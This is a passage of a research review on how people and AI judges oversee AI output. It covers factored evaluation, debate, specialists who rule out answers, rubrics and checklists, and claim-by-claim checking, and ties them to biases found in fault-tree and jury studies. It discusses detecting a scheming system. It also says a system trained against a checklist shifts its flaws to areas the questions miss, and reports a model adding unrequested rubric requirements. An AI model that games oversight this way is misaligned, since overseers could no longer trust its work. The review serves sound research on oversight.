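*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether summaries were faithful to the originals, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Some people scored each summary as a whole. Others marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses marked faithful. Three people judged each summary under each method.

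Scoring summaries clause by clause brought judges' scores much closer together. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between judges fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the main set of biomedical articles. Judging a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them, and would save much of the work.

But scores that are closer together aren't necessarily more accurate. If a summary has 25 clauses and two people each reject five, both give it 80%, even if they rejected entirely different clauses. Averaging many small judgments also tends to cancel out random errors, so the scores would move closer together even if people judged each clause no better than before. The two methods ranked the AI systems in the same order on average, and Krishna and colleagues had no independent record of the true errors, so they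 couldn't tell which method was more accurate. The judges were also experienced freelancers, some with a background in biomedical research, so the study doesn't show how non-experts would do.

*FABLES* (2024) split book summaries into claims but gave them to people who had read the whole book. When a second reader judged 115 of the same claims, the two agreed on 91.3%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies that they would have agreed on about 77% of the claims by luck. This design avoids the mistake about the heroine's hand because each judge answers a small question knowing the whole story, but it requires judges to read the entire book.

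In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked an AI system's answers using either the full source document, passages that a search tool had picked out, or an explanation written by a model. The passages and explanations both made people faster, but the explanations also led them to rely more on the AI system's answers and made them worse at detecting wrong ones. The study suggests that for complicated checks, people may be more accurate with the whole document. This fits Ought's results, in which short extracts often left out what a judge needed.

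In debate, a method of AI oversight, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a judge who sees the whole exchange picks the winner. The newest human results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% accuracy to 57.6%, while people who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to defend one answer did not improve. Combining judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, at 65.3%. Some of debate's benefit may come from finding evidence, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier studies debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the source text themselves.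 These percentages cannot be compared with Ought's 69%, because the claims were different and Carro and colleagues did not tune a threshold to the results.

### Sub-questions that stay hard

Factored evaluation works best if the steps eventually become simple enough for anyone to check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will happen with the judgments that matter most for AI safety. Suppose overseers need to know whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. Part of their evidence is an experiment on a different model, in which researchers deliberately planted a hidden flaw. One sub-question is how much the overseers can infer about the new system from that experiment.

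How relevant an experiment is to a system's safety is a smaller question than whether the system is safe, but a layperson could hardly answer it, and experts might disagree. Existing oversight methods assume that one person can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly. If that person misjudges the experiment's relevance, any safety assessment that relies on their judgment could be wrong, even if others have checked the rest carefully.

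Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting an argument still helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. The estimation experiments had mixed results on whether people judge the parts more accurately.

The answers to hard sub-questions are also difficult to combine, because their errors tend to have common causes. Suppose ten research papers each suggest that a system is not scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every paper misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is then at least one in 20.

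Dividing the papers among ten judges could make this harder to notice. Each judge might correctly report that one paper's conclusion follows from its assumptions, without knowing that the other nine papers share them. Someone could compare all ten papers, but factored evaluation was supposed to make that broad view unnecessary. It would take less work to have each judge list their paper's assumptions, then look for overlaps. This would catch assumptions that the judges recognise, but not those they all overlook. Bowkis and colleagues consider relying on a few key papers instead, but point out that the result would then depend entirely on whoever chose them.

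### Specialists who only rule answers out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, offer a partial way around the problem. Their method divides the work by expertise instead of splitting the argument into steps. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient's illness may still be able to say confidently that it isn't heart disease, which rules out one wrong answer.

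The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option from that field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the right answer. If the specialist says no, the developer knows one wrong option and checks whether the AI system chose it.

A system can avoid the ruled-out option and still be wrong, so the share of questions on which it avoids that option would overstate its accuracy. This is easy to correct. Suppose there are four options and the system is right 70% of the time. When it is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the ruled-out option, because there are three wrong options and the developer chose the specialist at random. The developer should therefore catch the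 system on 10% of the questions (a third of 30%), and can multiply that by three to get the error rate.

The developer needs more judgments, however, because ruling out one option provides less information than identifying the right answer. For a system that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, the estimate needs nearly four times as many ruled-out options as right answers to be equally precise. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it needs about 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues found that estimates from ruled-out options alone varied a great deal on a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries. On medical abstracts with fewer categories, the estimate was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% they got from right answers. Combining the two kinds of judgment gave the most stable estimates.

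The ruled-out options also served as feedback for automatically designing AI systems with several cooperating parts. On three sets of questions, the resulting systems outperformed ones designed by hand.

However, no real cardiologists or financial analysts took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from questions whose right answers they already knew. The results show that the mathematics works when specialists are always right about their own fields, but not whether real specialists would be. Occasional mistakes can have a small effect. In the four-option example, if specialists wrongly dismissed 5% of the cases that belonged to their field, and these mistakes were unrelated to the system's mistakes, the estimated accuracy would be about 67% instead of 70%. Mistakes that several specialists share, or cases that fall between two fields, could have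 a larger effect.

The method addresses the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues by replacing a vague question with one that a specialist may be able to answer reliably. It estimates how often a system is right across many cases, so it doesn't need to combine several uncertain answers into a verdict on one case. This also means it usually can't show whether a particular answer is right. If three of four specialists rule out their own options, the fourth option must be correct, but the developer would have to consult three specialists about every question to use this check.

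It also requires a complete list of possible answers. Engineers who each know one part of a product could use it to locate a fault, by confirming in turn that the fault isn't in their part. The hospital manager couldn't use it to check the drug trial summary, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a summary might mislead.

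## Rubrics and checklists for judging AI output

A judge who marks an AI system's output against a rubric usually sees the whole output, unlike the judges in factored evaluation. AI developers use rubrics to test and train systems. The judge is usually another AI model, so most of the evidence is about models rather than people.

### From answers to a mark

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have chest pain, and it replies in plain words that they should drive to a hospital at once. Here is an invented rubric for that reply, with points in the style of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems handle health questions.

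| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care | +10 | Yes |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Suggests that the person drive themselves | −8 | Yes |

Under the scoring rule in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available, and negative scores count as zero. This reply earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points out of 18, or 28%.

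Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*, weighting essential criteria 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded each pitfall as something to avoid, so a reply earns the weight by avoiding it. If the four criteria above have those labels in that order, the reply earns 1.3 out of 2.9, or 45%. The dangerous advice about driving lowers its score by 31 percentage points under this formula and 44 under HealthBench's.

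Both formulas let good advice make up for bad. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical advice in Chinese, is closer to a weakest-link rule, because an answer gets no credit unless it meets enough of its 30 criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues used the mark as a training reward. The system wrote 16 replies to each question, a model marked every reply, and training made the system more likely to write replies like those with the highest marks. This method takes far more marking than people could do.

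Asking about each standard separately predates these rubrics. In 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow using both people's answers about whether it had broken particular rules and their choices of the better reply. HealthBench, from 2025, is much more detailed, with 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, according to ClinConsensus. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, with GPT-4.1 answering 41,180 separate questions.

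### Models judging with and without a list

The most informative comparison is in Asgari, Ying and colleagues' *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026). They had a model judge the same outputs with and without a checklist, and counted both the sound outputs it passed and the flawed ones it caught.

Two of their tests used outputs that people had already labelled as sound or flawed. One set contained conversation summaries, and the other news summaries and answers based on several passages. A model wrote ten general questions for each set, such as whether the text drew conclusions the source did not directly support. The researchers applied a weakest-link rule to the answers to these questions. The last column gives the share of sound outputs passed minus the share of flawed outputs passed.

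| Outputs | Judging method | Sound outputs passed | Flawed outputs caught | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | One overall verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 67 |
| Conversation summaries | 3 questions | 86.3% | 77.4% | 64 |
| Conversation summaries | 10 questions | 76.7% | 83.6% | 60 |
| Answers and news summaries | One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 69 |
| Answers and news summaries | 3 questions | 77.5% | 92.5% | 70 |
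| Answers and news summaries | 10 questions | 41.2% | 95.0% | 36 |

The judge caught more flaws with the ten questions, but mostly because they made it stricter. They also made it much worse at telling sound answers and news summaries from flawed ones. On the question about unsupported conclusions, the judge failed more than half of the sound answers, because combining several passages takes a little inference, which the human labellers had accepted.

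The rule for combining answers caused some of the wrongful rejections. When the judge read the same ten points as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the sound outputs in this set instead of 41.2%. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results when the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall mark. Hiring research favoured fixed formulas, but those formulas added up many items, whereas under a weakest-link rule one badly worded question can determine the outcome.

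Questions written for the particular task did much better. In a third test, Asgari and colleagues planted flaws in security reports about invented computer networks. When asked for a single overall verdict, their main judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed every sound report but also every report that left out one of the two main problems. With six questions written by hand for each network, it passed 96% of the sound reports and caught every flaw. With twelve questions written by a model, it also caught every flaw but passed only 4% of the sound reports. Those questions required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems.

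Two other judge models gave nearly the same results with the same questions, so the wording of the list mattered far more than the choice of judge. The hand-written list is a best case, however, because its author wrote it with the planted problems in mind, and a developer checking real work doesn't know in advance what is wrong.

Researchers who know the correct answers can also identify which questions cause errors. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each rejected report equally among the questions it failed. If a sound report fails three questions, each gets a third of the blame for the wrong rejection. If a flawed report fails only one, that question gets all the credit for the correct rejection. This rule is equivalent to the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a result among its contributors.

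When there are no known answers, asking a model to improve a rubric can ruin it. In one series of revisions, the share of sound reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% as the model added its own requirements. Across the revisions, models deleted 186 questions, 78 of which had caught a flaw that no other question caught. Only two of the deleted questions had contributed to rejecting sound reports.

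### Do weaker judges gain more?

Some results suggest that a rubric helps most when the judge is weak, so rubrics could be especially useful to non-experts. Gunjal and colleagues gave model judges pairs of health answers. Each pair contained an answer that a practitioner had approved and a version that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric written for that question. The rubric helped judges of every size score the approved answer higher, and the smallest models gained most.

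However, the rubrics contained knowledge that the small judges may have lacked. A stronger model wrote them using a reference answer, and rubrics written without one helped less. Part of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer should contain. An expert's list could help a hospital manager in the same way, but a list written by someone who knows no more than the manager would probably help much less.

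The training results also suggest that a rubric and a reference answer each help. Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of one system on scores from different judging methods and tested each copy on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
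| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

HealthBench itself marks answers with rubrics, so this test favours systems trained on rubrics. The researchers also tested the systems on multiple-choice science questions with known answers, where the best rubric method beat training on a single overall score by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

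Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found mixed results with eight older models. When the models chose the better of two responses, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. Using a checklist only when a model's repeated verdicts conflicted made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist method on this task, but in none when the models scored single responses. Those scores were compared with the average of three experts' ratings, an unreliable standard because the experts agreed only weakly with one another.

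### Agreement with people, and among models

Several studies measure only whether a rubric brings a model's preferences closer to people's. In *RAVEL* (2026), a model judge matched human preferences on complete pieces of writing 92% of the time with a rubric and 72% without one. *ResearchQA* (2025) also found that rubrics brought models closer to experts' preferences between answers to research questions. These results are useful if the developer wants to imitate those people, but they don't show whether the people were right.

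Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several models on 5,003 rubric judgments that people had also made. On criteria with several levels, such as rating an essay from poor to excellent, the models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. On the judgments where Jev, a model that picks from fixed answers without writing text, was most confident but wrong, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, this would have happened about 50% of the time.

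Rao and Callison-Burch also had the models answer one criterion at a time and then all the criteria together. Separate answers are supposed to prevent halo effects, but the main findings were the same either way. A developer who asks three models to mark the same rubric may therefore get the same mistake from all three.

Model judges are sometimes stricter than experts and sometimes more lenient. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that its model judges were stricter than experts about whether a criterion had been met. In ResearchQA, by contrast, one model rated 26.0% of rubric items as completely covered, compared with 12.3% for experts.

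### Lawyers with a rubric and without one

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested experts, recruiting 51 practising lawyers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce three versions of each of 30 pieces of legal work, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate. On some tasks, a lawyer scored each version with a rubric written by other legal experts. On others, the lawyer compared the versions two at a time and chose the better one. The researchers treated the intended order of quality as the correct answer.

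The higher-quality version won 66.9% of the direct comparisons but got the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Each direct comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes to score one version with the rubric.

The difference looked much larger when the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task. The rankings from direct comparisons then had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the rankings from rubrics had an average correlation of 0.15. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship. Pooling cancels out random errors, so a modest advantage in each judgment can produce a nearly perfect ranking.

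The rubric did poorly, but this was not a clean test of rubrics against holistic judgment, because the lawyers without the rubric saw two versions side by side, which is easier than judging one alone. An overseer deciding whether to accept a single summary has nothing to compare it with. To isolate the rubric's effect, the study needed another group to give each version a single overall score.

The other difficulty is that the better versions were usually longer, and lawyers may have preferred longer documents. When the researchers reversed which version was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, hardly better than the rubric. But this correction may go too far, because careful legal work often needs more words.

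The rubric's criteria may also have measured the wrong qualities. The researchers had varied qualities such as depth, nuance and willingness to take a position, but two versions of different quality got the same score on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. If the criteria don't measure a difference, the scores won't reflect it, even when an expert is marking.

### Why experts agreed more in SciHazard

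In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report an unusually large benefit from splitting a judgment into parts, but the benefit is in agreement between judges. To measure how harmful an AI system's answers to dangerous scientific questions were, they had three PhD candidates in the relevant field judge each of 173 responses. The candidates gave separate scores for how workable the response was and how much it added to public information, and then an overall score for harm.

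The candidates' agreement on the overall score was 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.832 on a composite that the researchers calculated from the separate scores.

Some of that improvement comes from the formula, which adds the two scores, divides by eight and multiplies by a danger level from 1 to 5 for the original question. All three raters shared the danger level because a committee of models had set it. Suppose one rater's scores total 4 for each of two responses, and another's total 6 for each. If the danger levels are 1 and 5, the first rater's composites are 0.5 and 2.5, and the second's are 0.75 and 3.75. Both raters appear to agree that the second response is much more harmful, although each gave the two responses the same total.

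Even without the formula, agreement was higher on the separate scores, at 0.811 and 0.768, but those scores had better instructions. Each level of workability had its own description, such as a plan that is mostly complete with no critical gaps, while the levels of overall harm had labels like "Minor harm" and "Moderate harm". Clearer descriptions might have raised agreement on the overall score too. The candidates also always gave the overall score last, after a process that took nearly an hour and a half per response.

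The study therefore gives good evidence that specialists can apply two well-defined scales consistently, but no evidence about non-experts, because all the raters were specialists. It also can't show that the composite was more accurate, because the researchers had no separate record of how harmful each response really was. When they tested their automated judge, which uses the same formula, they treated the experts' composite as the truth.

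Another of their tests does have a known answer. The researchers changed critical values in harmful responses so that the procedures would no longer work, which should have lowered the scores. Their automated judge, which answers a checklist and looks up facts, lowered its scores by an average of 27%. Models that gave a single overall score hardly changed it. But an older method, which also splits the judgment but doesn't look anything up, changed its scores far more in response to added safety warnings than to the broken procedures. Looking up facts probably mattered at least as much as asking separate questions.

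Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee agreement among experts either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 answers from physicians about whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They answered yes 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases.

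The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good responses and split on borderline ones. They also disagreed more often when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out information, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Giving judges more context may therefore help more than rewording the criterion, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### What is known about non-experts

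No published study seems to have compared non-experts' rubric-based and holistic judgments of the same AI outputs against known answers. This comparison matters most for non-expert overseers.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing how non-experts use sub-questions. Communication experts, online crowdworkers and language models read 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions from four sets, such as whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more.

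The experts' median agreement with one another across the questions, corrected for chance, was 0.58. Median agreement with the experts was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.60 for a model. So sub-questions alone did not bring the crowdworkers up to the experts' level. The crowdworkers might have done even worse with one overall question, but the study did not include one.

The experts agreed most on questions about things they could point to in the text. Agreement was 0.77 on how much practical advice the supporter gave, but only 0.43 on whether the supporter had shown understanding. Some questions also overlapped. For example, one set asked separately whether the person would feel understood, validated, accepted and seen, and the experts' answers tended to rise and fall together, so a form with nine such questions can look thorough but provide little more information than a form with two or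 three.

"Does the summary name every side effect on this list?" is therefore a better question for the hospital manager than "Is the summary balanced?", though it is narrower.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Claim-by-claim fact-checking makes a new checklist for every text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. One model splits each sentence into small claims, a search tool finds evidence for each claim, and a second model decides whether the evidence supports it. In the strictest version, a sentence counts as supported only if all its claims are.

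This should help when a passage mixes several facts that someone can look up separately. If a biography gives the right birthplace and university but the wrong year of death, a person who gives one verdict on the whole passage may accept the wrong year because the other two facts are correct.

But splitting a text can change its meaning. Suppose the summary of the drug trial says, "In men over 60, the drug reduced heart attacks." A careless splitter might produce "The drug reduced heart attacks" and "The trial included men over 60." The first claim is broader than the original and may be false, so the checker could reject a correct sentence. The checker could also accept an incorrect one. If the summary says that the manufacturer stopped the trial because of side effects, the checker might confirm that the trial stopped and that there were side effects, but never check whether the side effects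 were the reason it stopped.

To avoid this, Magomere and colleagues had their model rewrite each sentence so that it made sense on its own, then note any relationship such as cause or comparison, and only then split it.

How finely a method splits the text also matters. The researchers compared two existing methods, FActScore and VeriScore, using the same model to split the text. People labeled which of ChatGPT's statements were correct. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected, so guessing would give 50%.

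| Text checked | Method | Average number of claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | FActScore | 11.1 | 72.6% |
| Single sentences | VeriScore | 2.9 | 82.3% |
| Longer passages | FActScore | 17.6 | 61.6% |
| Longer passages | VeriScore | 5.8 | 73.7% |

The method that produced fewer claims was clearly more accurate. More claims create more chances to reject a sound text, but the two methods also choose claims differently, so the number of claims may not be the only reason.

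Splitting texts into very few claims did not reliably work better. A third method, which averaged fewer than two claims per text, beat VeriScore on the longer ChatGPT passages but did worse on the single sentences and on both sets of texts from another AI system. It also used different models, so the comparison is rough.

All these checkers were models. Krishna and colleagues had people mark summaries clause by clause, but their experiment could not measure accuracy. People might do better than models if they repair a badly split claim by looking at the original sentence, or worse if they get tired after the tenth claim.

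### Training the people who judge

Jurors usually serve once, and nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right. AI developers can choose their evaluators, train them and keep testing them on cases with known answers.

For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), researchers gave several teams a pilot test and hired the most accurate team for each subject, all of which scored above 90%. They then gave these teams written guidelines and training, including an instruction to judge one criterion on the evidence and not the quality of the whole output. The test scores probably overstate how well the teams did afterwards, since the best score on a test is often partly luck. Because the teams took the test before the training, their scores show what selection can achieve but not what training adds.

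There is much more advice about training evaluators than evidence of its effects. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of studies in health care, found that some researchers blamed inconsistent ratings on poor training or on evaluators interpreting the same criterion differently. The review recommends specific questions, an example response for each score and practice rounds. These steps are sensible, but the review's advice doesn't show how much they would improve accuracy.

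Written guidance may do little by itself. Kumar and colleagues note that crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read complicated guidelines. Many mock juries similarly ignored their question lists. Removing evaluators with unusual grading patterns may not help much either. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the votes of seven such physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, because disagreement depended far more on the case than on the physician.

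Feedback on particular mistakes looks more promising, although the best example involves a model. Asgari and colleagues showed a rubric-writing model 36 security reports, each with the correct verdict and the verdict that the model's questions had produced. The model learned from the conflicting verdicts that advice on fixing problems was optional, and it stopped requiring it. A developer could show human overseers their mistakes in the same way and then test them on new cases.

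What the overseers learn depends on where the correct verdicts come from. If one expert supplies them all, the overseers may learn that expert's habits, including the mistaken ones. If the developer planted the errors, the overseers learn from facts, but they may get better only at spotting the kinds of error the developer planted.

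## What the questions leave out, and how a judged system can exploit it

A list of questions helps only with the flaws it covers. If nobody asks the hospital manager whether the drug's manufacturer stopped the trial early, the manager has to think of that question without a prompt. The best-known evidence on how people handle such gaps comes from an experiment about cars that won't start.

### Missing branches

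In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches for specific kinds of problems and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch.

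Two groups saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. They should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but mostly they didn't.

| Cause | Full tree | Starting, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
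| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems", given the full-tree answers | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first shortened tree, the share students assigned to "all other problems" should have grown sixfold, but it only about doubled. They blamed the battery and the fuel system instead. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An overseer who made the same mistake would think better of a piece of work because the list of possible flaws was short.

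Experience helped, but mechanics still underestimated what the shortened trees left out. Sixteen professional mechanics who saw the first shortened tree put 21.5 failures in 100 under "all other problems". The figure should have been 44.1, based on the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the missing branches but still didn't adjust fully for them.

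The students had no car to inspect, whereas the manager has the trial report and might come across the early stop. But the judges in Ought's experiment also had text to read, and they often failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

People also give a possibility more weight when someone spells it out, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In one experiment, people put the chance that a US death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

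Doctors also gave diagnoses less probability when a list didn't name them. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The first group put the chance of gastroenteritis at 31%, and the second put it at 16%.

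This imaginary patient had no known diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the longer list reminded doctors of real dangers or made them worry too much. Another of the experiments does have a standard to check the answers against. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the chance of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
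| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Only one of these four outcomes can happen, yet the estimates add up to 164%. All four estimates were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so here naming an outcome did make people overestimate it.

The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. A form that asks for a yes or no about one flaw may therefore be fairly safe. Asking the manager for the chance of each of ten flaws and adding them up is riskier, because the total could greatly exceed the manager's real doubt about the summary.

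The descriptions also changed what people did. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever, a headache and lupus, a disease of the immune system. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did, although any competent student could have thought of those possibilities without help.

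### The power to write the questions

Whoever writes the list decides which worries to spell out and which to leave under "other". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), the original fault-tree paper, found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two. Splitting a rubric question can change the result even if it doesn't change what the overseer thinks. If every question is worth the same, replacing one question about figures with three makes figures count three times as much. A company that writes the rubric for its own system can raise the system's score this way without anyone giving a false answer.

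The 1969 appeal of Benjamin Spock, a famous paediatrician who opposed the Vietnam War, is the classic legal warning about this power. The trial judge had written ten questions for the jury without consulting the defence. Nine combined three verbs (counsel, aid and abet) with three duties under the draft law, such as carrying a registration certificate, and the tenth was about hindering the draft system. In *United States v. Benjamin Spock* (1969), Chief Judge Aldrich of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit wrote that there is no easier way to reach a guilty verdict, and perhaps force one, "than to approach it step by step". A juror who wants to acquit may find each question hard to answer in the defendant's favour, and so vote for a conviction he would have resisted if he had considered the case as a whole.

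The court rejected the argument that jurors in criminal trials ought to follow the questions if they are fair and the answers are true, because the jury, "as the conscience of the community", may look at more than logic. That reason doesn't apply to the hospital manager, who shouldn't accept an unsound summary out of mercy.

The ten questions also treated the defendants as a group and left out each man's intent, a fault that does carry over. The court held that the defendants' agreement mixed lawful protest with illegal aims, so the prosecution had to prove that each man personally intended to further the illegal part. The court found too little evidence of that intent in Spock's case and ordered his acquittal. A jury could have answered all ten questions carefully without considering Spock's own intent, the issue that mattered most to his case.

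Defenders of question lists answer that a list can also protect defendants, because jurors who must confirm every element of a crime are less likely to convict when one is unproved. The experiments mostly support this. Sood's mock jurors acquitted more often with the questions, and the maid lost her lawsuit more often under the special verdict. But in both cases the accuser had to win on every question, whereas each question on the Spock list described another way of being guilty. If jurors wrongly say yes to each of ten accusations 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will find at least one accusation proved against an innocent person about 40% of the time. The effect of a list on the verdict therefore depends a good deal on whether the accuser must win on every question or only one.

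Comiskey thinks the court's worry is overstated and that judges can address it by clearly explaining the purpose of the questions. The trial judge had told the Spock jury to answer them only after finding a defendant guilty. The court doubted that jurors would follow this instruction, especially because the judge's last remark about the questions was that they would help the jury understand the issues. Other courts are less strict, including the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which disfavours special verdicts in criminal cases but doesn't prohibit them outright.

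### How many questions to ask

A longer list of questions can reduce omissions, but each added question usually covers a rarer flaw than the one before. Each still wrongly rejects about the same number of sound outputs.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 summaries are sound, and that each question leads the manager to wrongly reject 3% of the sound ones. If 50 summaries share a flaw and the manager catches it 80% of the time, asking about it stops 40 bad summaries but also rejects 24 sound ones. If only two summaries share the flaw, asking about it stops at most two and still rejects up to 24 sound ones. The question is then worth asking only if accepting a bad summary does at least 12 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That might well be true when the flaw concerns a fatal side effect, but not when it is a clumsy sentence.

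So no single number of questions is right for every task. The wording of the questions can matter more than their number, as it did with Asgari and colleagues' security reports.

Different considerations apply when the answers are used to train a system, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *OmniVerifier-C1*. They trained a model to check whether a picture matches its written description. The model splits the description into yes-or-no sub-questions and scores the picture by the share it satisfies. A weakest-link score would instead give 1 to a picture that satisfies all of them and 0 to any other.

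The weakest-link score gives a system in training the same feedback for a near miss as for a complete failure. When two pictures satisfy different numbers of sub-questions, the share of sub-questions satisfied always ranks them correctly, but the weakest-link score does so only if one of them is perfect. If there are three sub-questions and every total from none to three is equally common, that happens for half of such pairs. With 20 sub-questions it happens for fewer than one pair in ten, so the case for partial credit gets stronger as the list gets longer.

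But with partial credit, each flaw lowers the score less as the list of questions grows. If all questions count equally, a summary that leaves out a serious side effect loses 25 points out of 100 when there are four questions and only five when there are 20. On a long list, a system can therefore ignore a question that is hard to satisfy and lose very few points.

Liu and colleagues' proof also assumes that the description can be "losslessly decomposed", meaning that the sub-questions leave nothing out. This assumption is reasonable for "three red cups to the left of a dog", but much less so for a summary of a drug trial. Even with pictures, the measured benefit was small. The model trained on sub-questions scored 0.684 on a test of visual judgment, compared with 0.672 for one trained to give a single true-or-false verdict and 0.654 for the model before either kind of training. It did better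 than the true-or-false model on 13 of 16 kinds of task and worse on the other three, one of which involved physical motion.

### Training against the list

In the cases so far, the list of questions has missed flaws by chance. Once a system earns reward for satisfying the list, its flaws start to concentrate in areas the questions don't cover, because flaws there don't reduce its reward.

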